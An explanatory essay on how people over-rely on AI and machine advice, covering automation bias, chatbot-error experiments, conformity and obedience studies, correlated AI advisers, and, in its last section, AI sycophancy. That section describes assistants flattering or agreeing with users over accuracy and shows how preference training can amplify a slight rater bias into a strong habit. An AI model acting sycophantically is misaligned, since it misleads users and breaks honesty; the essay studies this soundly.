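Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination is zero if she accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as she gets better at telling them apart. A negative bias means she tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive bias means she tends to reject it. The doctor's discrimination is about 0.63 and her bias about −1.16, so she accepts advice far too readily.

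Suppose she becomes more sceptical, with a bias of zero, but no better at telling good advice from bad. She would then accept about 62% of correct advice and 38% of wrong advice. Alternatively, she might learn to spot errors, and accept 93% of correct advice but only 20% of wrong advice. The formula gives these accuracies:

| How the doctor treats advice she disagrees with | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
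|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Takes 93% of correct and 80% of wrong advice | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Takes 62% of correct and 38% of wrong advice | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Takes 93% of correct and 20% of wrong advice | 0.90 | 0.77 |

If she is only more sceptical, she does a point or two worse with the good system and about ten points better with the poor one, though she would do better still by ignoring the poor one completely. Learning to spot errors improves her results with both. It even lets her benefit from a system that is right only half the time, because she picks out the cases in which it corrects her.

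Berger and colleagues found the opposite bias from this doctor's in real people. They reanalysed ten datasets covering 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as spotting skin cancer, bowel lesions, deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews. People switched only 34% of the time when the AI system disagreed with them and was right, but they kept their correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. The system disagreed and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, so people missed roughly 14 chances to correct themselves. It disagreed and was wrong in about 13, and people made fewer than three new errors by switching to a wrong answer.

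That is mostly under-reliance, and it seems to conflict with experiments on what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, in which people often accepted a chatbot's wrong answers with little scrutiny. The results may differ partly because in half of Berger's datasets people had already judged the same cases without the AI system's advice, and so had an answer of their own to defend. The systems were also mostly specialised classifiers. The only chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5, which checked headlines and was right about just 52% of them.

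### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose a way round the problem, in which nobody has to judge the advice at all. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI system's answer either, breaks the tie. If both people are equally accurate and all three err independently, the accuracy is:

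accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

With two doctors who are each right 70% of the time, this gives an accuracy of about 83% with the good AI system and 70% with the poor one. That is more accurate than the first doctor's habit of accepting nearly everything, but no more accurate than a doctor who can spot errors. The poor system also no longer makes the first doctor less accurate than she would be alone.

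The researchers tested the method by pairing up people's existing unaided answers, and did not try it live. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets. The gain ranged from a negligible 0.2 percentage points, on beer reviews, to 6.6 points, and was 4.45 points when they pooled the data. It was largest for people who did badly on their own, at 8 points, compared with 1.9 points for the best performers.

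The gain comes from cases where the AI system is right. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI system 71% of the time, about twice as often as people given its advice switched to its answer. But they rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given advice, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. So when the AI system was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than advice. It still did better overall because the systems were right 77% of the time.

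Adding explanations to the advice did not close the gap. Across 16 versions of explained advice, the independent method was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel reviews, where people on their own were right 51% of the time and the AI system was right 87% of the time. People who are nearly guessing add little as tie-breakers, and they would have done better there to take more of the advice.

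The comparison also favours the independent method because it brings in a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, while the person with AI advice works alone. Some of the improvement may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements separate. A hospital might accept the extra staffing and save its most experienced doctors for the disagreements. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job usually has no second person available, and the question may not have a right answer.

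## Accepting a machine's answer without checking it

People often use a machine to save themselves the work of finding an answer. They can check its output or accept it unchecked, and since the 1990s psychologists have studied how often people accept output that is wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Early research on it concerned cockpits, where computers had begun to monitor the aircraft and advise the crew. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some participants had a usually accurate computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer didn't report a problem, they often missed it even though the instruments showed it (an error of omission). When it recommended the wrong action, they often took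 it even though reliable instruments contradicted it (an error of commission). Participants who had only the instruments did better at monitoring.

A patient who asks a chatbot to look over her prescriptions can make both errors. She makes an error of omission if it doesn't mention a dangerous interaction and she never reads the leaflet. She makes an error of commission if it tells her to double a dose and she does so despite the warning on the box.

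Inattention and trust can both produce these errors. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while an automated system watched for faults. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing, so a steady record seems to have made them complacent. But when watching for faults was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, which means too much trust alone can't explain the misses. A lighter workload would help someone who never looks at the instruments more than someone who sees that they conflict with the computer and believes the computer anyway.

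Participants in the newer chatbot experiments have little else to do, so competing tasks are a poor explanation for why they accept wrong answers. These experiments also measure almost only errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice. It is much less clear how often people miss something because a chatbot left it out.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, preprint, January 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave registered their predictions in advance.

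The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, where 359 people each solved seven puzzles. A third of them worked alone. The others had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, beside each puzzle and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, with a short, confident explanation each time.

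People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The chatbot figures include puzzles people attempted without opening the chat, so the effect on people who did open it was probably larger.

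The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" before the chatbot gave that answer still counts as following it. The roughly 15-point fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random.

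The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, about five points more than people working alone. The gap in confidence was larger: they rated theirs at 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Confidence was not reliably lower among those who had received more wrong answers, but nobody had told them which answers were wrong, so they had little reason to lose confidence.

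### Who followed the wrong answers

Trust in AI was one of the strongest predictors. People who reported more of it consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to accept its mistakes. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have raised their trust. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test accepted fewer mistakes. People who enjoy effortful thinking also accepted fewer when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments. In the first experiment, these people opened the chat less often and solved more of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, but those who consulted it were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

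A 2025 survey of office workers fits the finding about trust. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 people about times they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the puzzles, but they come from real jobs.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

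The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, this limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not make people consult the chatbot more, and they followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and only 12.1% when it was wrong. So a hurried person with a correct chatbot could do far better than an unhurried person without one, but the frequent users chose to rely on it and may differ from other people in other ways.

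In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

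| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Money and feedback helped people just as much when they had no chatbot, which suggests that a good part of the benefit came from trying harder in general. People still solved fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The gap was 19 percentage points with money and feedback and 12 without. The figures for working without the chatbot in this experiment rest on one puzzle per person, so the two gaps may not differ, but nothing suggests that money and feedback reduced the harm. The researchers did not test money and feedback separately.

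### Is AI a third system of thought?

Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". Shaw and Nave add AI as "System 3", which they describe as a part of people's thinking that runs outside the brain. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator, from cognitive surrender, in which she stops evaluating and takes the answer as her own. They grant that surrender can be sensible when the system performs better than she does.

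People's accuracy follows the accuracy of the chatbot they consult. This finding is solid, but it also fits the older and simpler idea that people often believe a confident adviser. None of the three experiments included a human adviser or a printed answer sheet for comparison, so they can't show that people treat AI as more than just another source. Landes and colleagues did compare AI with a human adviser, on moral questions, and found no clear difference.

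The way the researchers counted surrender is also open to question. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, and the researchers recorded this as surrender. In another 19.7% of cases, people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which the researchers recorded as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. But nobody observed how much thinking anyone did, and a person who answered "10 cents" may have thought hard about it and found the chatbot's explanation convincing. The offloading label is even stranger, because the people who rejected the answer and solved the puzzle ended up doing the work themselves.

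Shaw and Nave add a third system to two that other psychologists doubt. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that important assumptions behind two-system models are poorly conceived, including the idea that intuition and deliberation each produce their own kind of answer. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, go further, saying that the two systems do not exist. Both papers came out before the theory of System 3, so neither addresses it directly. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the two-system view is simplistic. In 2024, a group led by Massimo Chiriatti proposed that AI is "System 0", which suggests that the evidence does little to settle where AI belongs in such a scheme.

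The theory has nevertheless spread beyond psychology. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents managers with their argument that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments with seven puzzles cannot establish that, but they do show that wrong answers from a chatbot can make people less accurate than they would be alone. This finding holds whether or not AI is a system of thought.

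### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Every puzzle in those experiments called for an answer, but outside the laboratory people can also admit that they don't know, which is often the best response to a hard question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a July 2026 preprint by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, tested whether having an AI system available changes how often people admit this.

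The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. Their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also got Monica's car wrong but were often right on the other questions, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate AI systems are in general.

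In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers they had recorded earlier. This version, Study 1b, had 310 participants, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

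Study 2, with 812 people, also measured accuracy and confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI were right 28% of the time and people with it 10% of the time. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. For every 100 questions, the group with AI gave about 34 more wrong answers. The drop in "I don't know" answers can account for only about 16 of these. The other 18 replaced correct answers, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

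The group with AI may have copied nearly all of the AI's answers. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a white football kit, seem close enough to count as correct. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have been right about 11% of the time, which is almost exactly the group's result.

### Small stakes and advice that nobody asked for

Half of the people in Study 2 gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". With AI available, this incentive raised accuracy from 10% to 17%, and people requested advice for 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. But they still declined to answer only 2% of the time. On these averages, someone would lose about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 7 cents without it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

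Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that people had forgotten about the money, so in Study 3 they reminded participants of it before every question. "I don't know" answers then rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI, but also from 32% to 41% among people without it. The researchers had predicted that having AI available would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but none of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it.

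In the last experiment, the advice appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it. People who saw advice declined to answer 1% of the time and were right 7% of the time, compared with 35% and 27% for people who did not see it. With money at stake, those who saw advice declined 7% of the time and were right 14% of the time. The drop in "I don't know" answers therefore does not depend on people choosing to consult the AI. Someone who never opens a chatbot could still be affected by the AI summary that a search engine puts above its results.

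### Was it reasonable to follow the AI?

Following a source that is usually right is sensible, even though it sometimes leads to mistakes. A driver who follows satellite navigation to a closed road has had bad luck, but checking every route on a map would probably take her more time over a year than the occasional detour. Experiments that plant wrong answers could likewise make reasonable people look foolish.

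Marcoccia and colleagues designed their questions to meet this objection. They argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, people who stopped saying "I don't know" cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The design does rule out one explanation, that people declined to answer less often because the AI had given them the right answers. It also shows that having an answer available is enough to produce the change, whatever the answer's quality.

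People may still have acted reasonably, because they had no way of knowing that the AI would fail on these questions. Most had probably seen chatbots answer factual questions well. The payment rule made answering the better bet for anyone who thought they had more than a 50% chance of being right. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant that as a rough probability, answering was the right choice given what they believed, and their mistake was to believe the AI. People who are good at judging sources might still have suspected that a language model would be unreliable about the colour of a cartoon turtle, but most users lack the knowledge to suspect this.

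The small stakes also limit what the study can show. Looking for the right film clip to save 10 cents isn't worth the time, but someone who skips that search might check carefully if a wrong answer could make her ill. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere, and they did not test an AI that was usually right.

The third puzzle experiment is a better test of whether people respond sensibly to a poor source, because participants with feedback learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They still accepted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers. This result is not conclusive, because each person saw only seven puzzles and had few chances to learn how often the chatbot failed. Some participants would also have made the same mistake without the chatbot. It would be more informative to tell participants in advance how often the AI is right on such questions and then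 see whether they still follow it.

### What makes people check

Rewards for accuracy help, but by themselves they had only a modest effect in the film experiments. In the puzzle experiment, money and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. Motivation is most useful when people have some way to check an answer, which may explain part of the difference. Anyone can test an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding up the prices, but people can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have never seen.

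Accountability works in a similar way. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of commission when they were held accountable for accuracy. A hospital can hold its doctors accountable and later tell them which diagnoses were right, but someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage gets no such feedback, or gets it years later.

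Software can also ask people to commit to an answer before it shows the AI's. In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which gives a company that wants satisfied customers a reason not to use them. The methods also helped less with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are already less inclined to check.

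Committing first probably has another drawback, because people who have made their own estimate tend to give advice too little weight. A doctor who has to record her diagnosis first may reject more of the AI's mistakes but also more of its corrections. The method is most promising where the AI is often wrong or where people tend to accept everything it says, and much less promising where an accurate system advises people who already resist its advice.

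Explanations have a poor record as a remedy, although they are the most intuitive one. In the Communications of the ACM study mentioned earlier, they made people more likely to accept an AI system's answers, whether right or wrong. In the puzzle experiments, people accepted most of the wrong answers, all of which came with explanations. Those experiments had no version without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations made people more likely to accept the wrong answers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) raises the same concern about chatbots that display their step-by-step working. It argues that visible reasoning makes a system seem to have the abilities a person would need for the task, so users defer to it beyond what it has shown it can do. The argument is plausible, but it still needs an experiment that compares the same answers with and without the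 working.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task oneself. When people solved mazes with an AI system's help, explanations were useful if the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's mistakes easy to see. If a chatbot answers the bat-and-ball puzzle with "the ball is 5 cents and the bat is $1.05, which makes $1.10", the user can check that in seconds. But if it says that Monica drives a Fiat 500 because the car suits her practical character, the user has more to read and still has to find the film to check the answer.

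## Following the group and obeying authority

In the experiments on advice and puzzles, one source offered an answer and participants faced little pressure to accept it. A group can add pressure by making someone feel foolish for disagreeing, and a person in charge can add it by telling them what to do. Psychologists studied both kinds of pressure in the 1950s and 1960s, long before they could test whether a machine might exert them.

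### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a deliberately easy task. Seven to nine male students sat together and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of them were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student usually spoke second to last, so in those rounds he heard nearly all the others give the wrong answer before he gave his own.

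In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reported that students who judged the lines without a group made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the rest of the group gave wrong answers, 123 students answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, and only six went along with the group every time.

Asch told his helpers not to argue with the student, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers. In interviews afterwards, some students said they had decided they must be wrong, which is informational influence. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide the defect, which is closer to normative influence. A few said they hadn't wanted to spoil the results.

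A single opponent had little effect on students, who made errors 3.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 13.6% against two opponents and 31.8% against three, but larger groups, of up to 15, raised it little further.

With one ally who gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors as when they faced the group alone. Errors fell to 9% even when the ally chose a line further from the truth than the group's choice, so simply hearing someone else disagree seems to have helped. But when the ally joined the majority after six rounds, students gave in about as often as if they had never had one.

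### Later versions

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's task, with 4,627 people in 17 countries. On average, people gave the group's wrong answer 29% of the time, or 25% in the experiments that followed Asch's method most closely. Conformity was higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual, and in the United States it had declined since the 1950s.

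In the American experiments, people also conformed less to a majority from outside their own group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment with students in Bosnia and Herzegovina that found the same.

If people conform mainly to avoid disapproval, they should conform less when the group won't learn their answers. Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity, but only 14 of the 133 experiments they analyzed hid the answers from the group, so they could have missed a real difference.

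The effect has not disappeared. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants earned money for correct answers. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, the conformity rate was 38%.

Money does not always make people more independent. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which 90 people had to identify figures they had seen earlier. A cash reward cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but raised it when the task was hard. Conforming more on a hard task is reasonable, because someone who badly wants to be right but can't see the answer has more reason to follow the others. Rewards also helped more with the chatbot puzzles, where people could check their answers, than with the film questions.

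### Milgram's shocks

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake, raising the level by 15 volts each time. The switches went up to 450 volts, two steps beyond the label "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner was working for Milgram and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent.

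When a man hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in a fixed order, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 went to 450. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists had predicted about one person in a thousand would go that far.

The 65% figure comes from one version of the experiment, and Milgram's 1974 book describes 18, according to an article in Scientific American. Obedience depended heavily on who was physically present. When the participant sat in the same room as the learner, 40% went to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did.

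*Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) repeated the experiment but ended it at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protested aloud in one of Milgram's versions. In that version, 79% of the participants who continued past 150 volts went to the end. According to *The Psychologist*, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. If 79% of Burger's willing participants had gone to the end, about 55% of the whole group would have given the highest shock.

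That estimate assumes people would still behave as they did in the 1960s after 150 volts, which nobody has tested. Burger also repeatedly reminded participants that they could stop, according to Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever*. This should have made refusing easier. Elms (2009), who had worked as Milgram's assistant, questioned how far Burger's study counts as a replication.

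Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse to continue. This did not significantly reduce obedience, as Miller notes in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, although one dissenter had been enough to stop most of Asch's students from conforming. Milgram had found a large effect when two people quit one after the other, with only 4 of 40 participants obeying to the end. Burger's study had only 70 participants in all, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

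### Why people went on

Milgram thought his participants had stopped feeling responsible and come to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter. But they were tense as they obeyed, and aware of what they were doing. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter.

Some critics think that participants saw through the deception, or at least assumed that a university wouldn't let anyone come to harm. The 40 men's own ratings count against this, since on average they put the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. The critics get more support from an old analysis by one of Milgram's assistants, which Gina Perry and three colleagues published in 2020. It covered 23 versions of the experiment. In 18 of them, people who fully believed the learner was in pain stopped at lower voltages on average than people who had doubts. Disbelief probably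 inflated the obedience figures, but it can't account for all of the obedience, because nearly half of the obedient participants said in a later questionnaire that they had fully believed the shocks were real.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose and thought they were doing something worthwhile. They point to the fourth phrase, the most direct order. Burger and two colleagues later studied the recordings of his experiment and found that nobody continued after hearing that phrase.

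This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the most reluctant people heard the fourth phrase. In 2014 Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem by giving each participant only one of the phrases, in a task where people chose insulting words for groups of people. Appeals to science still worked better than orders. But choosing an insulting word is very different from shocking a man who has stopped answering. A participant in Milgram's laboratory could have cared about science, half doubted the shocks and found it hard to defy the man in charge, all at once.

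### Which of these pressures a machine can exert

A machine can appear expert, and it can present its instructions as part of a goal the user shares. It usually can't fire users, give them a failing grade or turn their friends against them. A delivery company can cut the shifts of a driver who ignores its app, but then the driver is afraid of the company rather than the app. Since people conform less to outsiders, they might also be expected to resist pressure from a group of machines.

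In 2018, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and three colleagues ran Asch's experiment with three small humanoid robots in place of the human group. Adults went along with people but not with the robots. Children aged seven to nine did follow the robots, which lowered their rate of correct answers from 87% to 75%.

Experiments on whether people obey robots have had mixed results. In a 2013 experiment by Derek Cormier and colleagues, a human or a robot kept telling people to continue the tedious job of renaming computer files. With the human, 86% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot, though only 27 people took part. In 2023, Tomasz Grzyb and two colleagues put a robot in charge of a shortened version of Milgram's experiment, and 90% of participants obeyed it to the end, the same share as obeyed a person. In both experiments, researchers had put the robot in charge, so participants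 may have been obeying the researchers. Milgram's participants also responded to the institution, as obedience fell from 65% to 48% when he moved the experiment from Yale to an ordinary office building.

### Copying a machine's judgement

Three other experiments from before 2025 tested how far people follow a machine that gives opinions but not orders. In Colin Holbrook's experiment, participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs, each marked as friend or enemy and shown for less than a second, then decided from memory whether to fire at one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. According to *Study* (2024), an account from Holbrook's university, UC Merced, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

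People changed their minds about as often for a box-like robot as for a lifelike one. The researchers had told everyone that the robot could be wrong. Even if it had been as accurate as the participants, each would have been equally likely to be right when they disagreed, so people who usually switched seem to have thought the robot more reliable than themselves. People switched far less often in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, but Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to go on, and the robot commented again after giving its opinion, with remarks such as "I hope you are right". A human partner might have swayed them just as much.

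Michal Klichowski asked 1,500 people which of six fictional characters was most likely to be a terrorist. Pearson reports in *Experiments suggest AI implementation without AI education ‘leads to increasing human stupidity’* that after seeing an AI robot pick one of the least likely characters, 85% made the same choice. People who hadn't seen the robot's choice chose more sensibly. Klichowski concludes that people assume AI is wiser than they are. Participants may also have taken the robot's choice as a hint about what the researchers wanted, much as some of Asch's students tried not to spoil his results. They had little reason to resist the hint because the suspects were fictional.

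Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) had people read advice from a language model or from other people, then roll a die in private and report the result for money. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, but advice that encouraged honesty had no clear effect. The language model's advice to lie increased lying as much as human advice did, even when people knew where it came from. The model had no way to punish anyone for being honest. Its advice may have worked by giving an excuse to people who were already tempted.

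### When several AI advisers agree

Three opponents were enough to produce most of Asch's effect, so someone who doubts one chatbot and asks two more might face a similarly persuasive group. In 2025 Tianqi Song and colleagues reported that people who discussed social issues with several AI agents felt more pressure, and changed their opinions more, than people who got the same content from one. The adults in Vollmer's experiment could see the right answer for themselves, which may be why the robots did not change their answers.

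*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites an experiment from the same year by Tsuchiya and Baba on disagreement among AI advisers. One dissenting adviser reduced conformity, as a human dissenter had in Asch's experiments, but wider disagreement confused people.

How much agreement should count depends on whether the advisers make their mistakes independently. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if independent advisers are each right more often than not, a majority of them becomes more reliable as their number grows. Suppose there are K advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. If they all agree, then:

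chance that they are right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^K)

If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they will be right about 93% of the time when they all agree. But AI models often learn from much of the same text, and some are built from others. Suppose the advisers draw on one shared source for half of all questions, so they all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other half, they make mistakes independently.

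| Advisers, all agreeing | Right if errors are independent | Right if half the answers come from a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 70% |

When 20 advisers share a source, their agreement is no better evidence than one adviser's word. Twenty independent advisers of this quality would almost never all agree, so if all 20 do, their answer almost certainly came from a shared source. Real models fall somewhere between the two columns, and nobody can tell exactly where from their answers. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli in which nine AI judges were worth two effective votes.

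Asking one model the same question repeatedly has a different weakness. Even if the answers are independent, asking more times makes a wrong majority more likely when the model is wrong more often than right on that question. Agents that read each other's answers also lose their independence. Sasahara and colleagues point to experiments in which language models gave up correct answers when simulated peers agreed on a wrong one, but did so less often when one peer argued for the correct one.

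People are not good at allowing for shared errors. In experiments that Sasahara and colleagues cite, people often treated related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Many of the students who went along with the group in Asch's experiments did consider the possibility of a shared error. They suspected that the others were following the first speaker or had all fallen for the same optical illusion, but Asch found that they still gave in when they had to answer.

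Disagreement among advisers is less alarming than it looks. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent about 61% of the time. Even a narrow majority is some evidence. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right about 85% of the time, the same as two advisers who agree. But a vote does not measure what is at stake. If one adviser in five warns that two medicines interact dangerously, the patient should ask a pharmacist. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that systems keep such warnings visible even when the majority disagrees.

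## Agreement and flattery

The students in Asch's experiments gave in to people who disagreed with them, but a source can also gain influence by agreeing. If a healer tells a diabetic patient that he was right to distrust drug companies, the patient has learned nothing about insulin, but he will probably like the healer better and may trust him more.

### Why people trust those who agree with them

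In 1961 the psychologist Donn Byrne showed students an attitude questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly filled in. Students liked the stranger more when the answers matched their own. They also rated him as more intelligent, better informed and more moral.

It is partly reasonable to trust an adviser more when he agrees with you. Suppose a woman is 80% sure of her view, and she thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. If he agrees with her, the chance that he is good rises from 50% to about 60%. If he disagrees, it falls to about 34%. But this calculation assumes that he formed his opinion independently of hers. If he would have agreed with anything she said, his agreement is no evidence that he is good.

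Flattery and agreement are two of the main methods of ingratiation, the psychological term for deliberate efforts to win someone's favour. Roos Vonk reported in 2002 that people who are flattered like the flatterer more than onlookers do, apparently because they want to believe the praise. In 2010 Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave people a clothes shop's leaflet that praised the reader's sense of style. Readers could tell that everyone got the same compliment and discounted it in their considered opinions of the shop, but their quick, automatic reactions were more favourable.

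*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested flattery from a computer on 41 people who worked with it on a shared task. One group received praise that they believed reflected their performance. A second group received praise after learning that it had nothing to do with how well they did, and a third got only neutral feedback. The people who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better, thought they had done better and rated the computer more highly than the people who got neutral feedback. Their answers resembled those of the people who thought the praise was sincere, but groups of about 14 are too small to show that the two kinds of praise work equally well.

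Those results are all self-reports, but the same researchers also measured behaviour. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer. Deutsch and Gerard had doubted that a measuring instrument could exert normative influence. People evidently respond socially to a machine that praises or helps them, although enjoying its praise is different from fearing its disapproval.

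### How training rewards agreement

An AI system is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user instead of being accurate or giving good advice. Developers have mostly not aimed for this, but the usual way of training an assistant can produce it.

Suppose a user shares a business plan. One answer praises the plan and another, equally well written, lists its flaws. If people who compare such pairs choose the praise 55% of the time, a preference model trained on their choices will learn to score praise slightly higher. The usual model turns scores into choices like this:

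chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A 55% chance corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 between the scores. Engineers then adjust the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty and training runs all the way to its optimum, then:

new odds of praise = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of praise rise about sevenfold, so an assistant that used to praise half of all plans would praise 88%. These numbers are invented, and real training includes other goals and usually stops short of the optimum, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. If users then rate the new assistant's answers, the developer can use those ratings in the next round of training.

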